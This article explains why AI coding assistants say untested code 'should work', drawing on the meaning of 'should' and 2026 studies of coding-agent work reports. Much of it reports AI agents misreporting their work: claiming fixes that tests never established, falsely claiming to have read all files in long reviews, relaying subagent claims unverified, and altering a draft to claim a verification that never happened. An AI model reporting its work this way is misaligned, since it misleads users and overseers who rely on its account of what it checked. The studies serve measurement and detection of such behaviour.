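# Why AI coding assistants say that untested code should work

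## What does an assistant tell you when it says code "should work"?

An AI coding assistant is a language model that people use to write or change software. A user describes what a program should do, and the assistant replies with code and usually a few sentences about it. In those sentences, the assistant often assures the user that the bug is gone or that the script should work now. Sometimes it has run the code first, but the wording alone seldom shows whether it has. The user still has to rely on that wording to decide whether to check the code, build on it or release it to customers.

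### How a language model produces code

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for each possible next token based on the conversation so far. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. It generates code the same way. Nothing in this process runs the code, so a model can write a complete program, followed by "this should work", before any computer has run any of it.

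Training sets those probabilities in stages. In pretraining, a training program runs the model on a very large body of text, much of it public source code, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts each next token better. The model learns what code tends to look like and how people write about code when they hand it over.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes later. People choose which of two answers they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

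Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check in place of the prediction of human preference used in RLHF. The model attempts a task such as fixing a bug, a program runs tests on the result, and training makes attempts like the ones that passed more likely. Code does run during RLVR, but that is no evidence that the program a user later receives has ever run.

The code an assistant writes tends to look good whether or not it works. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warns that sensible variable names, convincing comments and a clear structure can make a reader confident enough to skip checking it.

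### Chat assistants, coding agents and their reports

A chat assistant without tools can only return text. It can read code that the user pastes in and reason about what the code will do, but it can't run the code. The user runs it and reports any error message.

A coding agent can edit files, run commands and read the results itself. Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* defines an agent, at its simplest, as a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the output, and the model generates the next step. Willison's *Agentic manual testing* defines a coding agent by its ability to execute the code it writes. Some products with an ordinary chat window can also do this, so you can't reliably tell from a product's appearance whether the assistant could have run anything.

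Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It gives the model its tools, instructions and limits, such as which commands need the user's permission. The transcript is the full record of a session, including every message, tool call and tool result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent finishes. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

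Few users read a transcript. They read the work report, which is the assistant's account of what it did and what it established, and may be a page long or a single closing line. A statement in a work report is an unsupported claim if the transcript contradicts it or does not establish it. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled reports from real sessions between developers and agents and found at least one unsupported claim in more than a third of them.

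Much of the dispute over these claims concerns tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the software under chosen conditions and compares the result with what the programmer expects. A test of a tax calculator might enter a price of 100 and a rate of 20 per cent, and fail unless the answer is 120. Programmers group tests into suites. When a database or remote service is slow or awkward to reach, they often test with a mock, which imitates it.

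### A ladder of evidence

Suppose a user asks for a script to rename holiday photos by the date they were taken. The assistant may know very little or a good deal about whether its script works, and what it can justifiably tell the user depends on how much it knows.

| What has happened | A sentence it justifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant wrote the code | "Here is a script to rename the photos. I have not run it." | All of its behaviour |
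| The code compiles | "The script compiles." | Whether it renames anything |
| The code ran once | "I ran it on three sample photos and it renamed them by date." | Every other kind of photo |
| The tests passed | "The twelve tests pass on this version." | Whatever the tests do not exercise |
| Someone confirmed the behaviour in the user's own setting | "I ran it on a copy of your folder, and all 240 names are right." | Later changes and rarer cases |

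Willison says in *First run the tests* that if code nobody has executed works once deployed, that is pure luck. This is too harsh for a ten-line script, which a good model will often get right at the first attempt. But a user who has only the text of the script cannot easily tell whether it contains a subtle mistake.

A compiler translates code into a form that a machine can execute and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, but it has no information about what the user wanted. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, the user needed a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent changed a form and the server code behind it, got a successful build (compilation and packaging), and reported that all changes were in place. However, the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still had plain text boxes.

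Running the code once catches errors that a compiler may miss. For example, a language model sometimes calls a function that does not exist, and Willison points out that the first run immediately produces an error message. A run without errors can still produce the wrong result, and it is evidence only about the version that ran. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compares each builder's final report with its recorded actions. It finds six unsupported reports in the tasks that called for a new agent. In four of the six, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. If an assistant edits code after the last run, even slightly, the edited part is untested.

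Passing tests are better evidence, though how much better depends on what the tests execute. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examines a repair to Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Programs often hold text in a buffer, and a call to "flush" forces it out. In Django, calling flush on a component that wraps an output stream had no effect on the underlying stream. The official test writes some text, calls flush, writes more text, and then checks whether the underlying stream was flushed at least once.

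Two runs of the model Qwen3-Coder produced the same patch, which triggers a flush on every write but doesn't fix the explicit flush call. The writes alone satisfied the official test. The patch also passed the additional official checks, and the agent claimed a fix in both runs. Gao then cleared the record after the first write and called flush by itself, and nothing reached the stream, so flush still didn't work even though the official tests passed. The patch also crashed on output objects that accept writes but have no flush function, which the original code had handled.

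Tests can also fail to start. In another Django task from Gao's study, an agent edited a function to use a name it had never imported. The test runner needed that function to start, so it crashed before reaching either of the two tests the task required. The agent still claimed to have fixed the problem. Gao used two fairly small open models and doesn't estimate how often such failures happen, so these cases show only that a program can be broken even when its test suite passes or the transcript includes a test command.

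Confirming that the code works in the user's own setting removes most of the remaining doubt. Willison notes that a web server can fail to start even when its test suite passes, so he tells his agents to start the server and send it real requests. The check also has to cover the right version. In one of Yang and colleagues' sessions, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had tested the previous version, which was still running.

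### What "should" means

"This should work" is nearly always a prediction. "Should" can express expectation ("the parcel should arrive on Tuesday") or duty ("you should test your code"), and software writing often uses both senses. For example, "the function should return a list" is a requirement in a specification but usually a prediction in a work report.

Linguists traditionally treated the predictive "should" as a weaker "must". On that account, something that "must" be true is true in every possibility compatible with what the speaker knows, and something that "should" be true is true in most of them. Copley (2004), in *So-called epistemic should*, raises a difficulty for this. It is a contradiction to say that Max must be there but that you have absolutely no idea whether he is, yet the same sentence is acceptable with "should". If the traditional account were right, the sentence with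 "should" would also be contradictory, because the speaker would be claiming to have an idea and denying it.

Copley's solution is that the speaker describes what is true if things go normally. Someone who says "Zoe will win" assumes that things will go normally, while someone who says "Zoe should win" only expects them to, and so can add "in fact, she will" without repeating herself. Copley (2006), in *What should "should" mean?*, similarly distinguishes "should" from "must", since only "must" presupposes that things go normally.

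Normal is also different from likely. In an example from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, an urn holds nine red marbles and one blue, and someone draws the blue one. It is fair to say "It was likely that the marble would be red", but strange to say "The marble should be red", because drawing blue isn't abnormal. Philosophers still dispute whether this "should" belongs with words like "probably" and "might", but the examples make it hard to read the word as a claim that something is likely.

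On this analysis, "this should work" means that the code works if conditions are normal. Normal conditions include the expected version of each library, a typical configuration, outside services that behave as documented, and no mistakes in the code itself. A speaker can have good grounds for saying this without having seen the code run. But software mostly fails when one of these conditions does not hold, and "should" leaves open whether they all hold, which is what the user most needs to know.

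It can still be reasonable to infer a result from what normally happens. Yang and colleagues discuss a report in which an agent claimed that an installation command had generated a file. The transcript showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command had succeeded, but nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the command ordinarily generates that file. A new program has no such track record, although its author can draw on how the libraries it uses ordinarily behave.

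The marble example suggests why "should" is hard to translate into a percentage. Models' other hedges are hard to translate too. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists phrases that OpenAI's GPT-4o attached to its answers to science questions, with a mean probability for each. "I think" has a mean of 0.710 and "I'm confident" has 0.645, the reverse of the order that most English speakers would expect. The model is old and the questions have nothing to do with code, so the figures are only a reason not to assume that a model's hedge has its everyday strength.

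### The same words from a chat assistant and from an agent

When a chat assistant cannot run code, "this should work" can be an honest hedge. The assistant can only infer what the program will do from its text and from what the assistant has learned about the language and libraries. The hedge is better if the assistant states the conditions, as in "this should work with version 3 of the library; I have no way to run it here."

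A coding agent that says code "should work" makes the same literal claim, but the user hears it differently. A mechanic who has just test-driven a car may say "that should do it", and the customer assumes that the mechanic has checked the car and is being modest. A user who knows that the agent can run code will tend to hear its "should" the same way and assume that it tested the code. If it didn't, the claim is misleading even if it is true.

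When an assistant says code "should work", the listener can't tell whether it did a partial check or none. People say "should" in both cases, because after a partial check they are extrapolating from something they have seen succeed. Some listeners no doubt conclude that nothing was run, since a speaker who had seen the code work would have said "it works", but that reasoning doesn't rule out a partial check. The assistant could settle the question by saying what it ran.

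Some agents are also restricted in when they can run code. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces harness instructions that tell an agent to hold off on running tests under certain approval settings. An agent that follows such an instruction and writes "this should work; I have not run the tests" is not misleading anyone.

Researchers use different standards to check agents' reports of their work. Yang and colleagues do not treat a claim as unsupported just because a test is missing. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) counts an agent as claiming success only if its final message contains no hedge. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares final messages with command logs to find, among other things, agents that claim passing tests without having run any. None of these measures captures "should work".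 No published study appears to count how often assistants use the phrase, or how often the code works when they do. The case against it therefore rests on the meaning of "should" and on individual sessions.

### A plugin that "should start normally"

One such session, which Yang and colleagues label r5260, concerned a plugin for OpenCode, a harness for coding agents. Startup was hanging. The agent rebuilt the plugin and ran a test that initialised it in isolation, with a mock client instead of a connection to OpenCode. The test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent then told the user that the plugin "should start normally", assured them that startup would not hang, and asked them to try again. The user tried immediately, and startup hung.

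The agent had run a test that passed, and it had fabricated nothing. But the test showed only that the plugin could initialise with a mock client in place of the real one. It did not touch OpenCode's actual services, while the agent's sentence was about startup in the user's own installation. On Copley's reading of "should", the sentence holds if the real services respond to the plugin much as the mock did, and whether they would was very close to what the user wanted to know. Programs commonly hang because one component is waiting for another that does not respond, and a mock that responds promptly will not reproduce that fault.

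Yang and colleagues grant that "should" and the request to retry preserved some uncertainty, but they count the claim as unsupported because the closing assurance went further than a suggestion to try something out. This is slightly debatable, since many developers would have considered "should start normally, please retry" fair warning if the agent had stopped there. But even that shorter message would not have mentioned the mock client, and without knowing about the mock, the user could not judge how much the 19-millisecond pass proved.

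Yang and colleagues propose a replacement that omits "should" and states that standalone initialisation with a mock client finished in 19 milliseconds, and that startup in OpenCode "remains to be checked". It is about as short as the original, and it would have been true whether or not the next attempt hung.

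## How often do coding assistants claim more than they have checked?

The plugin session is a single example, so we can't tell from it how common such claims are. Three studies from 2026 give headline figures of 23, 37 and 80 per cent. These differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. The 23 per cent is a share of the problems that users complained about, the 37 per cent is a share of ordinary work reports, and the 80 per cent is a share of long file reviews that the agent had left unfinished.

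### Reports from ordinary work

Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring an everyday rate. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool and agreed to publish the logs. The researchers picked 500 sessions at random and took one complete work report from each, except for 33 sessions that had none to take. They excluded 16 reports as outside the study's scope and another 16 because they could not settle whether those belonged, which left 435.

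One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and a second checked the judgements. A claim counted as supported only if the records covered all of it, including the version of the code and the conditions. The researchers called a claim unsupported only if there was evidence against it or it was a specific assertion that went beyond the records. An agent that wrote a function without testing it would therefore pass if it reported only that it had written the function.

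Of the 435 reports, 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one unsupported claim. Sixty-two had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. If the reports are treated as a simple random sample, the 37 per cent figure could be off by four or five percentage points in either direction by chance alone.

A typical report makes several claims, so the rate for single claims is lower. Yang and colleagues don't state that rate, but they tested an automatic checker, FaithDetector, on 2,356 of these claims, and its accuracy figures imply that roughly one in five was unsupported.

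The headline figure counts small and large errors alike. In one of the sampled reports, the agent described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The page had a "Load more" button instead, so the claim was false, though a user might not care. The figure may also be too low. The researchers left a claim undecided when the records didn't show whether it was true, and they counted a report as clean if its only doubtful claims were undecided.

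It's also uncertain how far the result applies outside SWE-chat. The developers in it are early adopters working on public projects, and sessions whose output they abandoned may have left no logs, so the worst sessions could be missing. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models wrote 94.9 per cent of the annotated responses in the collection. The 37 per cent figure therefore mostly describes the Claude models that developers were using in the first months of 2026.

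### What the claims get wrong

To sort unsupported claims into types, Yang and colleagues needed clear cases, so they looked for sessions in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. This gave them 339 claims to classify, separate from the 435 sampled reports. Two of the researchers classified the claims independently. Their agreement averaged 0.757, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Some claims belong to more than one type, so the shares below add up to slightly more than 100 per cent.

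In 45 claims (13.3 per cent), the agent misreported an observation. One agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for formatting faults and common errors, and filtered the output to show only lines containing "Checked". This left one line, which showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." But Biome can print that line alongside a list of errors, and the filter would have hidden the list. A later check found a formatting error.

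Another 28 claims (8.3 per cent) relied on evidence about something else. One agent wrote a fix and told the user that it was already on a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project. That pull request had been merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix, so the merged code didn't contain it, even though the agent had pushed it to the right branch.

Most of the claims, 235 or 69.3 per cent, overstated what the work had achieved. In 110 of these, the agent had left out part of the job, as in the session where it changed one form to a dropdown menu and missed the other controls on the page. In 56, it treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result, as with the plugin and its mock client.

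The other common fault, found in 71 claims, was code that didn't work under a condition the agent's promise covered. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, then told the user to refresh the page and search again to see every serious finding. But the page's search requests still specified a limit of 100, which overrode the new default.

The remaining 42 claims (12.4 per cent) were faulty technical explanations, such as a guess about a bug's cause that the agent presented as fact.

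The 69.3 per cent figure can't be applied to work reports in general, because it covers only claims that a user noticed and an agent then admitted were wrong. Users are much more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a slightly wrong count. Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when the agent had done something, or what the action had changed. Agents may rarely invent work, but it could equally be that users rarely catch them, since a user who sees only the finished code can't easily tell which files the agent opened.

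### What users notice and what it costs them

Tang and colleagues studied complaints on a larger scale, using 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. The sessions involved agents built into code editors and agents that run in a terminal, and they included all 5,785 sessions then in SWE-chat. The researchers looked for "misalignment episodes", in which the agent departs from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer objects or corrects it. A language model, GPT-5.4, extracted 29,896 candidates, then in a second pass discarded almost half as poorly supported by the conversation. Two people checked a sample of 200 from the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93 per cent of the sample genuine.

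Inaccurate self-reporting appears in 22.58 per cent of these episodes. Agents more often broke an explicit instruction (38.33 per cent) or misread what the developer wanted (26.95 per cent). In one example of a false report, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place, and cited "executable verification" among its checks. When the developer tried to add an extra IP address, the database returned an error because the column for it did not exist.

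The 22.58 per cent figure corresponds to about 3,640 episodes and is not a share of sessions. Even if each episode came from a different session, fewer than 18 per cent of the sessions would have contained a false report that the developer objected to.

For SWE-chat alone, the same arithmetic allows a rough comparison with the sampled reports. Yang and colleagues began their search for admitted errors with 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' self-reporting episodes, which came from at most 21 per cent of SWE-chat's 5,785 sessions. But when Yang and colleagues took one report from each sampled session, 37 per cent of these reports contained an unsupported claim. Most likely, users let many such claims pass, either because they didn't notice or because the error didn't matter to them. Part of the gap may come from episodes that GPT-5.4 missed.

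Tang and colleagues also found that, between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes of all kinds per user message fell, while the share that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose. False reports did not necessarily become more frequent. To use invented numbers, if episodes fell from 100 to 50 per thousand messages and the share rose from 20 to 25 per cent, false reports would fall from 20 to 12.5 per thousand messages.

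The rise in the overall share of false reports may also be partly due to a change in the mix of sessions. False reports made up 26.66 per cent of episodes in terminal sessions and 20.36 per cent in editor sessions, and terminal sessions are concentrated in the later months. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two kinds of session separately, the share still rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. Yang and colleagues cite the trend as a sign that unfaithful reporting is a growing concern, but these figures do not support that conclusion.

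Yang and colleagues also measured what happened after a user challenged a claim, in 286 cases where they could tell when the matter ended.

| Follow-up after a challenged claim | Mean | Median | One case in ten exceeded about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the user | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls by the agent | 35.19 | 19 | 86 |
| Recorded working time, in minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32 |

The working time covers the model's responses and the commands it ran. It leaves out the gaps when the user was reading, testing or typing, so it doesn't measure how long the user spent on the problem. The means are well above the medians because a few cases took very long.

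Some of the follow-up was work that the agent should have done in the first place. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and asked about it. After trying another branch name without success, the agent found that it had pushed to the project's main repository, while the pull request tracked a contributor's separate copy. It then pushed the changes there. An honest first report would have saved the user from having to find the problem, but someone would still have had to push the changes to the right copy.

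Users were also less happy in these exchanges. A language model labelled 40.28 per cent of their messages as dissatisfied, against 17.90 per cent of messages from other sessions. The figure was still 30.71 per cent after excluding the first challenge in each case. These figures don't isolate the effect of the false claim, because in many of these sessions the software also wasn't working, which is annoying even when the agent reports it honestly.

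Agents rarely correct such problems unprompted. Across all the kinds of misalignment that Tang and colleagues recorded, only 1,504 episodes were visibly resolved within the session, and the agent corrected itself without a complaint in about 45 of those. The researchers found episodes by looking for complaints and corrections, so they will have missed errors that an agent fixed before anyone objected. The true rate of self-correction is therefore probably higher.

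### Claims to have read files that the agent never opened

A user can't easily see whether an agent opened a file, but a transcript records it. For their OverclaimBench tests, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents five long review jobs and used the transcripts to check whether each agent had opened the files it was supposed to review.

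Three of the jobs concern code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of the configuration behind a company's servers, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two are planning a software team's work from its backlog and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job involves between 100 and 519 files. Each proprietary model can handle all the text in any one job at once, so those models did not skip files for lack of room. The agent is asked to report how it scoped the review, and nothing in the instructions pressures it to cheat.

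The researchers use a very lenient standard for reading. They count a file as touched if any tool showed the agent at least one line of it that appears in no other file. One search result is enough, but a file name is not. An agent that has seen one such line and claims to have read the whole file therefore doesn't count as overclaiming.

A program works out from the transcript which files the agent touched. If the agent missed any, a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, assigns the final report to one of three groups: those that disclose the gap, those that leave it out without claiming a full review, and those that falsely claim a full review. Smyth and colleagues call the second group omissions, and count both the second and third as misleading. To test the judge, they had it assess every incomplete run eight times, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7 per cent of the time.

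Twelve models were each run 20 times on every job, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them, or 67.9 per cent, the agent left at least one file untouched. It claimed a full review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213 and disclosed it in 152. The reports in the first two groups, 80.4 per cent of the incomplete runs, were misleading.

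| Model | Runs with untouched files | Misleading, as a share of those | Falsely claimed a full review, as a share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 75.5% | 73.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 75.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 82.5% | 73.7% |
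| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 82.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 85.0% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 90.2% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 94.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 96.2% | 56.4% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim. It mostly didn't mention the files it had skipped, so it looks like the most honest model in the last column but falls in the middle in the column before. Claude Opus 5 made 36 false claims of a full review and had no omissions. The table doesn't cleanly rank the models, because most of them ran in their own company's harness, and the harness affects how an agent works. Gemini's row covers only the planning and proof jobs, which have the largest collections.

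Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the payments service's 221 files and told the user that it had read all 221, adding that this was "not a sample".

The omissions are harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents.

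The same models can also disclose what they haven't checked. In another run, Opus 5 told the user that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and that the main gap in its review was 113 proofs it hadn't read.

### Whether a false claim hides real defects

A user might not mind an unread file if the agent still found everything important. To test whether agents did, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection before the runs. In one case, someone had switched off the response to a fraud-detection system's alarm. In another, a service stored customers' full card numbers and returned them on request.

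Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 720 of 1,237 chances to report a planted defect, or 58.2 per cent. Agents that had touched every file missed 342 of 1,055, or 32.4 per cent.

Agents missed defects because they hadn't read the relevant lines, not because they falsely claimed to have read everything. They reported a defect 83.2 per cent of the time if they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8 per cent of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a partial review missed even more defects, at 76.8 per cent, partly because many of those runs came from the proof job, where the defects were hardest to find. But their users knew that the review was incomplete. The users who most need a warning are those whose agent skipped the file with the defect and then claimed to have read everything.

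Agents that had touched every file still missed 32.4 per cent of the defects. Some had seen only part of the code, since 17.8 per cent of the runs that touched every file brought up less than half of the lines. Agents can also read a line without checking it.

In a separate trial, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off on it. In some runs, the model approved the proof. Its reports in those runs restated the faulty step in its correct form, without noting the change, and claimed that every step had a justification. The faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it from memory, though they don't claim to have shown this. Counting the files a model opened would not catch this kind of overclaim.

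Smyth and colleagues also made the jobs demanding on purpose. They chose large collections with scattered evidence, partly because real projects look like that and partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the jobs mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. The 67.9 and 80.4 per cent figures therefore apply to long, tedious reviews. An agent that has to fix a bug in two files has much less reason to skip anything. OverclaimBench also does not measure whether agents run the code they write.

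### What the companies report about their own models

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. By 2026 some of these cards covered models' false claims about completed work, but they contain few numbers that an outsider can compare.

For its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with the older GPT-5.5 and cut them off partway. It then simulated the next reply with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what work it had completed about 30 per cent less often. However, OpenAI made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and it used a loose threshold for statistical significance. Its simulated rates also typically differ from those in real use by a factor of about 1.5, although comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error. The improvement may well be real,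 but its size is uncertain.

OpenAI ran a similar simulation on its own employees' coding sessions. It lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours and describes it as usually low in severity. In one example that looks more serious, GPT-5.6 Sol changed an internal research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. When someone challenged this, the model found that the script had been given the expected answer and that the calculation described in the draft had never produced it.

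These remarks give no rate for overclaiming in coding sessions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* highlights a figure of 0.00251, about a quarter of one per cent of coding tasks, but this appears to come from a chart of actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. Most overclaiming is less severe than that, so the chart would leave it out.

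Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic tracks this behaviour as "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, but they don't repeat its figures. They also quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the agents to which it hands parts of a job, without verifying them. The main agent may therefore repeat a subagent's false statement.

In a more recent card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. An agent that overclaims to a user has usually received no such instruction, so this result doesn't measure how often agents falsely claim to have finished a task.

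Newer models have been released since most of these measurements were made. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released both on 9 November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the new system card's assessment that Mythos 5.2 is poorly calibrated about how novel its research ideas are. That assessment concerns biology research, and a model that overstates the novelty of its ideas may still report accurately which tests it ran.

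Agents' reports on their own work may matter more as agents take on larger jobs. Mediasat describes a trial in which an Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 build a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. Nobody could read the full transcript, so anyone who wanted to know what the agents had checked would rely heavily on the agents' own reports.

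### Why the figures cannot be averaged

The figures of 23, 37 and 80 per cent can't be meaningfully averaged, because each is a share of something different. OpenAI's 30 per cent is a change between two models, reported without a starting level. The studies also use different criteria, so Yang and colleagues can count a small slip in a report, while Tang and colleagues count a case only if a user objected.

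The choice of denominator can reverse a result. In a second experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues told agents to do all the work themselves in 600 runs and to delegate substantial parts of it to subagents in another 600.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with untouched files | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading, as a share of those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
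| Misleading, as a share of all 600 runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

With delegation, a larger share of the incomplete reviews misled the user. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so a user who delegated was about a third less likely to receive a misleading report. Smyth and colleagues emphasise the first comparison, which is right for judging how candidly an agent reports a gap. Someone deciding whether to use subagents would care more about the second. Measured across all runs, the main experiment's 80.4 per cent becomes 54.6 per cent.

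The three studies support one another less than independent studies would. Yang and colleagues sampled reports from SWE-chat, which is also part of Tang and colleagues' data, and used Tang and colleagues' annotations to find admitted errors. Anything unusual about the developers in SWE-chat therefore affects both studies. OverclaimBench is separate, but it tests a task on which the researchers already expected agents to fail.

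For a developer reading one report from an ordinary session, 37 per cent is the most relevant figure because it is the only one based on ordinary reports. It is the chance that something in the report is unsupported, but it doesn't show how serious the problem is, which could be anything from a wrong label for a button to a fix that never reached the live service. For a long review of many files, OverclaimBench is the better guide, and an agent's claim to have read everything is weak evidence that it did.

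## Why does code go untested when the assistant could run it?

When a coding agent hands over code with an untested fault, it has usually run something, but not the part that is wrong. Ordinary obstacles and mistakes can cause this, even in an agent with no tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

### How often agents test

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* has the largest count of how often agents test their code. It gives ten models chains of 20 requests, each asking for a change to a real Python project. Each request starts a new conversation, but the agent works on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests check each submission, and the agent never learns the result. The agents ran a testing tool before 97 per cent of their 55,487 submissions.

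By the time an agent submitted its code, a passing run was only a weak sign that the code was right. Submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests 8.3 per cent of the time, against 8.6 per cent for all submissions, which implies a rate of about 9 per cent for those without one. Testing may still have helped the agents find and fix errors earlier, but there were too few untested submissions to show what happens without it.

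Models differ much more in how often they write new tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to check patches for 500 real issues from Python projects. The harness included advice to test edge cases but otherwise left testing up to the agents.

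| Model | Issues solved, of 500 | Issues for which it wrote a new test file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 372 | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 371 | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 359 | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 317 | 97.6% |
| MiniMax M2 | 305 | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 300 | 88.4% |

GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file for only 2.4 per cent of its patches and solved nearly as many issues as the leading model. It may have tested some of the others, because the count covers only new Python files with names that mark them as tests. It misses runs of the project's existing tests and quick checks typed at the command line.

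Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions for four of the models. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write at least one new test file, it did so for most issues. It again solved 359 issues, including 27 it had not solved before, but failed to solve 27 it had previously solved. Gemini 3 Pro, given a similar instruction, solved five fewer. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek not to write new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer issues and DeepSeek solved 9 fewer.

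None of these differences is statistically significant, but Kimi's result is compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points, so new tests may help a little. The agents could also run existing tests under every instruction, so the experiment measures what new test files add and provides little evidence about working without any tests.

### When the environment is missing or broken

A test can't start unless the machine has the right compiler, libraries and settings. Agents often work in a container, an isolated environment that software builds from written instructions. If the build fails, the agent can still write code but can't run it.

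In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) gave agents 35 tasks that each required installing a software analysis tool, such as a bug finder, and running it on an open-source project. Set-up was much of the work. In 67 of the 182 failed runs that the researchers examined in detail, the agent got stuck building the container, installing the tool or compiling the project. One agent used all 120 of its permitted steps trying to build an analysis tool without realising that the C++ compiler and its companion programs were missing.

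Bouzenia and colleagues chose tasks with a difficult set-up, so such failures are probably less common in everyday coding, where the project often runs already. The figures also don't show how often an ordinary bug fix goes untested because of a broken environment.

A messy environment can also make an agent too pessimistic. In one run, package installers blocked one another and wasted 17 of the agent's 25 steps. The analysis still ran and correctly reported three warnings, but an outdated status message about the container then misled the agent, and it never recognised that it had succeeded.

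### What testing costs

Tests take time, and their output takes up space in the context, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K2 Thinking used 49.0 per cent fewer input tokens per issue and 35.4 per cent fewer model calls without new test files. GPT-5.2 wrote 19.8 per cent more output tokens when it had to create tests.

Long output can also hide the one line that explains a failure. Bouzenia and colleagues built an agent, AnalysisAgent, that shortens logs to their beginning, their end and any lines that match known error patterns. Without this filter, its success rate fell from 89 to 51 per cent. They ran each version only once on the 35 tasks, but the drop is large.

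Extra testing can add steps without fixing more bugs. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In a further experiment, Mehta told GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before its first edit. The average run grew from 10.5 to 17.2 steps, but the share of runs that fixed the bug barely changed, from 44.4 to 44.0 per cent.

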